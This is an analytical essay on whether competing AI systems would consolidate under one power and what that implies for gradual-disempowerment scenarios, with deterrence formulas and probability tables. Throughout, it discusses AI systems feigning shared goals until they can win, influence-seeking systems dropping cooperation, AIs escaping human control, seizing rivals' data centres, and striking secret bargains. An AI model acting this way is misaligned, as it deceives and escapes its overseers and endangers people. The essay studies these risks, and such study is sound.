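Physical inputs are much scarcer. An AI system needs advanced chips, large amounts of electricity and suitable sites. Hendrycks and Khoja think powerful states could block the supply of the best AI hardware for months or years. This scarcity slows the leader's growth, but also that of newcomers. An outsider like those Dehio credited with saving Europe would first have to obtain chips from suppliers that the leader might control. Scarcity also makes existing data centres more attractive to capture.

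Nuclear weapons have protected states that could not match the strongest army, and analysts disagree about whether they would still do so against a leader in AI. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) uses a formula to explain how a rival's ability to strike back discourages an attack. A state attacks only if victory is worth more than

V = (I + (1 − π)D) / π,

where π is the chance that a first strike destroys the rival's weapons, D is the damage from retaliation if it does not, and I is the upfront cost. Suppose I is 10, D is 1,000 and π is one half. Victory must then be worth more than 1,020. If the rival could not retaliate, D would be zero and the threshold would fall to 20.

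*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* argues that the loser of a race to advanced AI would be in this second position, because a winner that controlled its AI would dominate the loser in every field. James Fearon, a political scientist whose work on war Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein use, disagrees in his contribution to the volume with Kreps. A nuclear state can build decoys, move its weapons unpredictably, disconnect them from networks and find other ways to deliver them. An attacker also cannot rehearse destroying a whole arsenal under realistic conditions. Fearon concludes that even a state with huge economic and military advantages from AI could not safely invade a nuclear rival.

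His argument is more convincing because it identifies specific obstacles, while the formula depends on how complete the winner's domination would be. But Karl Mueller, another contributor, warns that a state might launch a preventive attack because it believed a rival was about to gain the ability to disarm it, even if that was technically impossible.

Nuclear deterrence would protect an AI system without nuclear weapons only through a state that had them. The state's arsenal would make it dangerous to seize the system's data centre by force. Disrupting the data centre by cyberattack would be much less dangerous, because few governments would use nuclear weapons in response to a failed training run.

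States could also make AI projects harder to destroy. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends making the American AI industry more resilient, following the Cold War idea that forces able to survive an attack are less tempting targets. Hendrycks and Khoja want states to avoid drastic hardening, because their scheme depends on every project remaining vulnerable.

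Several rivals may endure without having to match the leader if all the main rivals can survive an attack. But if only the leader can survive one, the others have lost their best means of stopping it. The balance of power therefore depends less on whether attack or defence has the advantage than on whether that advantage is the same for every rival.

### Human authority over AI systems

The companies that run AI systems and the data centres that house them are subject to law. A government can forbid a merger, arrest a thief or order a power company to disconnect a site. As long as the government can enforce such orders, a weaker AI system may lose its users to a stronger one, but not its chips.

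This protection applies only within a country's borders, because no court can make China and the United States share their computing capacity. Each government could use the AI systems in its territory against the other. A government could also concentrate its own AI industry by combining several companies into one national project.

Human authority also depends on continued human strength. Bengio and colleagues argue that agreements tend to hold when neither side can be sure of winning a conflict. An AI weaker than humans might accept a mutually beneficial arrangement, or pretend to share human goals, until it could win. Rendall and colleagues consider two ways anarchy among states could give way to hierarchy. A state with a decisive advantage in AI might place itself above the others, or an AI that escaped human control might place itself above them all.

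An authority above the rivals differs from the other conditions because it may weaken as the rivals grow stronger. Unlike a mountain range between two armies, a court might lose its power over AI systems as they become more capable. Google would suffer enormously if it refused to obey a judge, because it needs workers, electricity companies and customers. An AI system that no longer needed them would have much less to lose.

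### How many poles thousands of copies make

All of this assumes that we can count the rivals. Thousands of copies of one model may be running at the same time, some for its developer and others for customers. Most copies control too few resources to count as separate poles, but treating them all as one pole assumes that they would act together.

Under the test Kaufman and colleagues apply to states, two copies of the same model are separate actors if they serve different owners and oppose each other in a negotiation. Two different models would form one pole if they reliably worked for the same goal. In August 2026, METR reported that many of one developer's agents had acted together. Agents can evidently coordinate on a large scale, but this does not show whether they would stay united if some could gain by breaking away.

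The choice can greatly change the count. Suppose five AI systems each control a fifth of the available computing capacity, so there appear to be five poles. If three of them run copies of the same model and those copies begin to cooperate, there are three poles, even though no system has conquered another and there are still five owners. The largest pole has 60 per cent of the capacity, so the other two could not match it even if they combined theirs.

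Copies might also diverge. Charles V's brother and son belonged to the same dynasty but ruled separate states with separate interests. Copies that work in different places accumulate different information and instructions, and developers may retrain them for different purposes. Nobody has yet had the chance to study over long periods whether such differences would outweigh a shared origin.

Rival states may treat a country and its AI companies as a single power. Patell and Guest cite research in which Chinese military analysts treated AlphaGo, a game-playing system built by the private company Google DeepMind, as an extension of American state power. If governments think this way, they may balance against a country even when its AI companies compete fiercely with one another. There would then be more developers than poles that other states think they face.

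### Whether AI systems are more prone to consolidation than states

There is a good case that AI systems are more prone to consolidation. A winner could put captured chips to work at once, without having to govern a hostile population, and distance would not weaken its attacks. Its copies might cooperate more closely than Qin's officials or Rome's allies did. Once AI systems did most of the research, followers would have fewer people to hire or question to learn a leader's methods. These differences affect how easily a winner can use its gains and how quickly followers can copy a leader, the two conditions that best fit the seven outcomes.

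One can also argue that AI systems are less prone to consolidation. A thief can copy in hours what took a state decades to build, and the loser of a fight may be able to destroy the hardware the winner wanted. A single rival might sabotage a leader that no coalition could defeat. AI systems also depend on factories, power stations and workers they do not control, and nuclear-armed states can protect the territory where these are located.

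The second case fits present conditions better, because people still do much of the research, guard the data centres and enforce the law. But most of its advantages could disappear as AI improves, whereas the ability to run copies on captured hardware would remain. It would be a warning sign if rivals no longer caught up with the leader within months, or if neither they nor any government could shut down the leader's data centres.

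## What this implies for slow-failure scenarios

Every slow-failure scenario assumes that no single AI system takes over before people have lost their influence. Some also require competition to last for decades, while others could continue under a single power.

### How many powers each scenario assumes

*What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019) describes a failure in two stages. In the first, AI systems get better at reaching goals that are easy to measure. Police forces reduce reported crime partly by suppressing complaints, and companies raise profits by manipulating their customers. People correct the worst cases for a while. Eventually the problems become too complex to understand without AI, and the AI systems people use to fix them also pursue measurable goals. There may never be a moment when everyone agrees things have gone wrong.

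In the second stage, some AI systems turn out to seek influence for its own sake. They behave well as long as doing so earns them more responsibility. Then a war, natural disaster or cyberattack sets off a chain of failures in automated systems, and the AI systems that seek influence stop cooperating because people can no longer recover. Christiano expects this to leave "a bunch of powerful influence-seeking systems", but he does not discuss what they would do to one another.

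His scenario depends on AI having time to spread through the economy and government, which he thinks is less likely the faster AI advances. If progress were very fast, he would expect something closer to a single system seizing power, and the same problems would arise inside one laboratory instead of across the world.

*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (Critch, 2021) relies more on competition. In its scenario, companies adopt software that can do their managers' jobs, and those that refuse fall behind. The automated companies trade mostly with one another, in what Critch calls a "production web", until they need nothing from anyone outside it. Their goods are so cheap that nobody can persuade a court that consumers are worse off. Countries with strict rules loosen them or lose importance. Eventually the companies use up the farmland, water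 and oxygen that people need to live.

Critch tells several versions of this story. Managers lose their jobs first in one and engineers do in another, but the ending stays the same because competition keeps pushing companies to automate. He compares this to a group walking to a restaurant, which keeps going if one person wanders off. Shutting down one harmful company would therefore change little, because another would take its place.

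But a company whose AI faithfully served its shareholders could automate just as fully and compete just as well. It would spend its profits on what the shareholders wanted, presumably including breathable air. Competition explains why companies automate, but people would die only if they had also lost the ability to direct the AI, or if each company did damage that it had too little reason to prevent.

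*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) observes that people have influence partly because others need them. Wages make up about 60 per cent of American GDP, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. States that live on oil revenue depend less on their citizens and tend to be less responsive to them. If AI did most of the work, people everywhere could lose bargaining power in the same way, even if every AI system followed its instructions and none sought power. The paper distinguishes relative disempowerment, in which people grow richer but control a shrinking share of the economy, from absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to afford necessities.

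Competition matters in this account too, since firms and states that keep people in charge lose ground to those that don't. If one power won, the competitive pressure would end, but people would not get their bargaining power back, because a single world government with an automated army and tax base would not need its citizens either. *Gradual Disempowerment* therefore depends less on lasting rivalry than the other two scenarios do. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies gradual loss of control as a multi-agent risk with no single culprit or defining event, a description that fits Critch's story best.

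### One winner or a lasting balance

*Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity* argues that the world cannot stay both plural and unstable for long. As AI advances, several groups might each gain a decisive strategic advantage at different times, and it is implausible that none of them would use it to secure its position. The essay gives even odds that the world will settle into a lasting arrangement by the end of 2031.

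Its forecast assumes that the leading project tries for dominance two-thirds of the time and avoids catastrophe in a quarter of those attempts, so one nation ends up dominant about 17 per cent of the time. The project seeks a shared outcome the other third of the time and avoids catastrophe in three-quarters of those attempts, so a shared outcome occurs 25 per cent of the time. In the remaining 58 per cent, humanity is destroyed or disempowered. These figures are one person's guesses. They describe the balance of power among nations, not AI systems, so the 58 per cent includes futures with one ruling AI and futures with many.

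The argument also works only if decisive leads arise at all. If nobody ever gains one, the unstable period could continue.

*Multipolar AI is Underrated*, an essay inviting applications for Foresight Institute grants, argues for a world of many AI systems mainly because it might be better than one under a single authority. A single authority would be a single point of failure, and rivals who expected one to take over might attack first. The essay concedes that a world of many systems would face repeated takeover attempts, and it does not claim that such a world is more likely.

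The time needed to build and use a lead gives better reasons to expect that several competing powers will persist. Developers now need months to train a new model, so a leader with a three-month lead would complete about one extra round of improvement before its nearest rival reached the leader's current level. To become dominant, the leader would have to use that advantage almost immediately. Winning elections or buying up the supply of chips would take much longer, so a cyberattack is the most plausible route. If the attack failed, several weaker rivals could combine against the leader, as players of strategy games often do.

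This reasoning is sound for today's developers, but an AI that could improve itself without training a new model might need only days for each round of improvement. The rivals might also fail to unite, as Qin's rivals failed to.

### Four paths

Rivalry may last while people lose their influence. For this to happen, the strongest AI systems must have little to gain by attacking one another, perhaps because nuclear-armed states protect them or because the loser could wreck its own data centres. Companies and governments must also keep replacing people with AI, with no one stopping them in time.

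Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, thinks gradual scenarios are weakest on that last condition. He objects that they include feedback that speeds up the loss of influence but none that slows it, and that they leave out serious social conflict. People also react to what they expect, much as a rumour can cause a run on a sound bank, so a backlash against AI might come well before the harm. This is a fair criticism of any scenario that meets no resistance. But Kulveit and colleagues argue that resistance might fail because companies could use their growing wealth to influence governments and public opinion.

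A balance among the strongest AI systems would not necessarily protect people, just as the balance among Poland's neighbours did not protect Poland. In the fastest of Critch's stories, three automated organisations avoid war by dividing the Earth into three sectors, and people still die out. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein are more hopeful. If each AI had a 10 per cent chance of sharing human values, a single winner would probably not share them, but about a tenth of a large population would side with people, who could join coalitions as small states do. This argument holds only if the chances are independent, and systems trained by similar methods might nearly all share the same fault. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein also accept that people could become a "civilian casualty" of wars among AI systems.

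On the second path, people lose their influence first and one AI wins later. If AI systems ran the courts and the police, or could safely ignore them, the law would no longer stop one system from seizing another's data centres. Humans' loss of control would then make consolidation more likely. Christiano's second stage could easily lead to this outcome, since the surviving systems would have no authority above them.

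Rival AI systems could also merge or strike a bargain. In one ending of *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario by Kokotajlo and others, the leading American system and its Chinese rival make a deal and take control together. A deal like this lasts only if the weaker side can trust the stronger one to keep it. *Multipolar AI is Underrated* mentions research by Critch and others on programs that read each other's code to check whether the other will cooperate. A large neural network is much harder to read than a short program, so rival systems might prefer to design a joint successor that serves both.

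Governments could make a similar bargain. *Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity* describes a scenario in which the nuclear powers move all advanced AI development to one site that each can inspect. Several governments would then have a say in what the one leading AI system did. A government could also offer a bargain in bad faith. In the essay's reading of the other ending of *AI 2027*, one nation offers its rivals token concessions and uses the extra months to gain a decisive lead.

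On the fourth path, diffusion keeps leads small throughout. This requires followers to keep copying quickly after AI systems have taken over most of the research, and to have enough chips to use what they copy. If one system then behaved badly, the others might contain it if defence was not much harder than attack, and developers could learn from the failure. But the same diffusion would give more people access to help with cyberattacks and biological weapons, and it would not necessarily keep people in charge. Critch's story begins when researchers publish an algorithm that every company can use, so this path can turn into the first one unless people keep control of the systems that spread.

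The early signs would be partly different:

| Path | What people might notice early |
|---|---|
| Rivalry lasts while people lose influence | The leading developers stay close together, while AI makes more of the major corporate decisions and governments get more of their revenue from AI profits |
| People lose influence, then one AI wins | The same at first, then one system's share of computing capacity climbs and governments fail to enforce orders against it |
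| Rival AI systems merge or bargain | Systems with different owners settle matters between themselves in ways that people cannot check, or rival governments adopt a common system |
| Diffusion keeps leads small | Followers still catch up within months when AI does most of the research, and newcomers can still buy chips |

Kulveit and colleagues propose several measures of how much influence people are losing. Statisticians could record AI's share of GDP separately from the shares of labour and capital, and track how much money AI systems spend without supervision. The complexity of new laws would be a rough guide to whether citizens can still understand them. None of these measures separates the first path from the second, because the two look identical as long as governments can enforce the law. On the third path, there might be no warning of a secret bargain. Rising incomes would not be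 reassuring either, because people also grow richer during relative disempowerment.

### How long a balance might last

Suppose a system of rivals has a 0.2 per cent chance each year of coming under one power. The chance that this happens within 400 years is 1 − 0.998⁴⁰⁰, or 55 per cent. If strategic events such as wars, alliances and inventions ran 100 times faster, 400 years' worth of them would fit into four years, and the system could face the same 55 per cent chance of consolidation in that time.

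The 0.2 per cent is only an illustration, and we cannot infer the right figure from history. Europe stayed plural for 450 years, but a system with a yearly risk of 0.5 per cent would last that long about one time in ten.

For slow failure, the important question is whether one power wins before people have lost their influence. At a risk of 0.2 per cent per year of events, the chance that it does depends on how long that loss takes and how fast events run:

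| Time people take to lose influence | Events at the historical pace | 10 times faster | 100 times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 15 years | 3% | 26% | 95% |
| 40 years | 8% | 55% | Over 99.9% |

The result depends heavily on the assumption that every part of a bid for dominance gets 100 times faster. Suppose a bid takes ten years, with eight spent on research, planning and negotiation and two on building factories and power stations. If AI speeds up only the research, planning and negotiation, those eight years shrink to about a month, but the whole bid still takes 2.1 years. The overall speed-up is then about fivefold, and the 400 years become about 83 instead of four.

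Uneven acceleration could also change how often bids succeed. If attacks became much faster but alliances still had to wait for parliaments to approve them, more bids would succeed and the balance might not last even four years. If copying sped up the most, fewer bids would succeed.

The calculation also assumes that the risk stays the same from year to year. In China it evidently rose after Qin's reforms. Among AI systems it might fall as rivals secure their data centres. At 100 times the historical pace, the yearly risk would start at about 18 per cent. If it then halved every year, the chance of any one power ever winning would be only about 32 per cent.

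Another problem with the right-hand column of the table is that wars, mergers and treaties cannot run 100 times faster while people still have to approve them. They would speed up mainly as people handed these decisions to AI systems, and by then people would already have lost much of their influence. The column therefore probably exaggerates the chance that one AI wins before people lose that influence. It is a better guide to how long rivalry might last afterwards. One AI could still win first if a single government or company handed over its decisions early, while people elsewhere were still in charge, and moved too fast for the rest to respond.

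### Why the date of consolidation matters

A slow-failure scenario requires rivalry among AI systems to last only until people can no longer recover their influence. Suppose people lose control to several AI systems over 15 years, and one of these systems defeats the others ten years later. The world ends up with a single ruler, as critics of slow failure predicted, but that ruler took power from other AI systems, because people had already lost theirs. To refute the scenario, critics have to show that one system would win while people could still recover their influence, not just that one would win eventually.

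If one AI won in the third year, the slow-failure story would be wrong, even though some of the mechanisms it describes might have helped the winner. For example, companies that had already handed their management to AI would be easier to take over.

The date also affects what people can do. While several powers compete and still depend on people, governments can regulate companies, customers can leave a harmful system for a rival one, and a state that fears another has a reason to seek allies. A single dominant AI could remove all these options at once. On the slow path they weaken gradually, so early decisions matter more than the distant ending suggests. Bostrom warned in 2002, in a passage that Kulveit and colleagues quote, that near-term choices may decide whether a slow decline becomes inevitable.

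Even a slow failure may leave people only years to act, rather than generations. Kulveit and colleagues also quote a 2024 estimate by Critch, who put the chance that people would gradually cede control to AI and die out as a result at 50 per cent, with most of that risk falling between 2030 and 2040. This estimate is a personal judgement.

The remedies differ as well. If one project might soon gain a decisive lead, the urgent task is to watch that project and be able to stop it, but this would do little against a gradual loss of influence to all developers at once. For that, Kulveit and colleagues suggest requiring human oversight of critical decisions and taxing AI revenue to support human work, though they expect such limits to delay the loss at best. These measures would need international agreement, because a country that adopted them alone could fall behind. Governments might have time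 to negotiate it if rivalry lasted 40 years, but if it lasted only four, they would have to begin before they could tell which scenario they faced.
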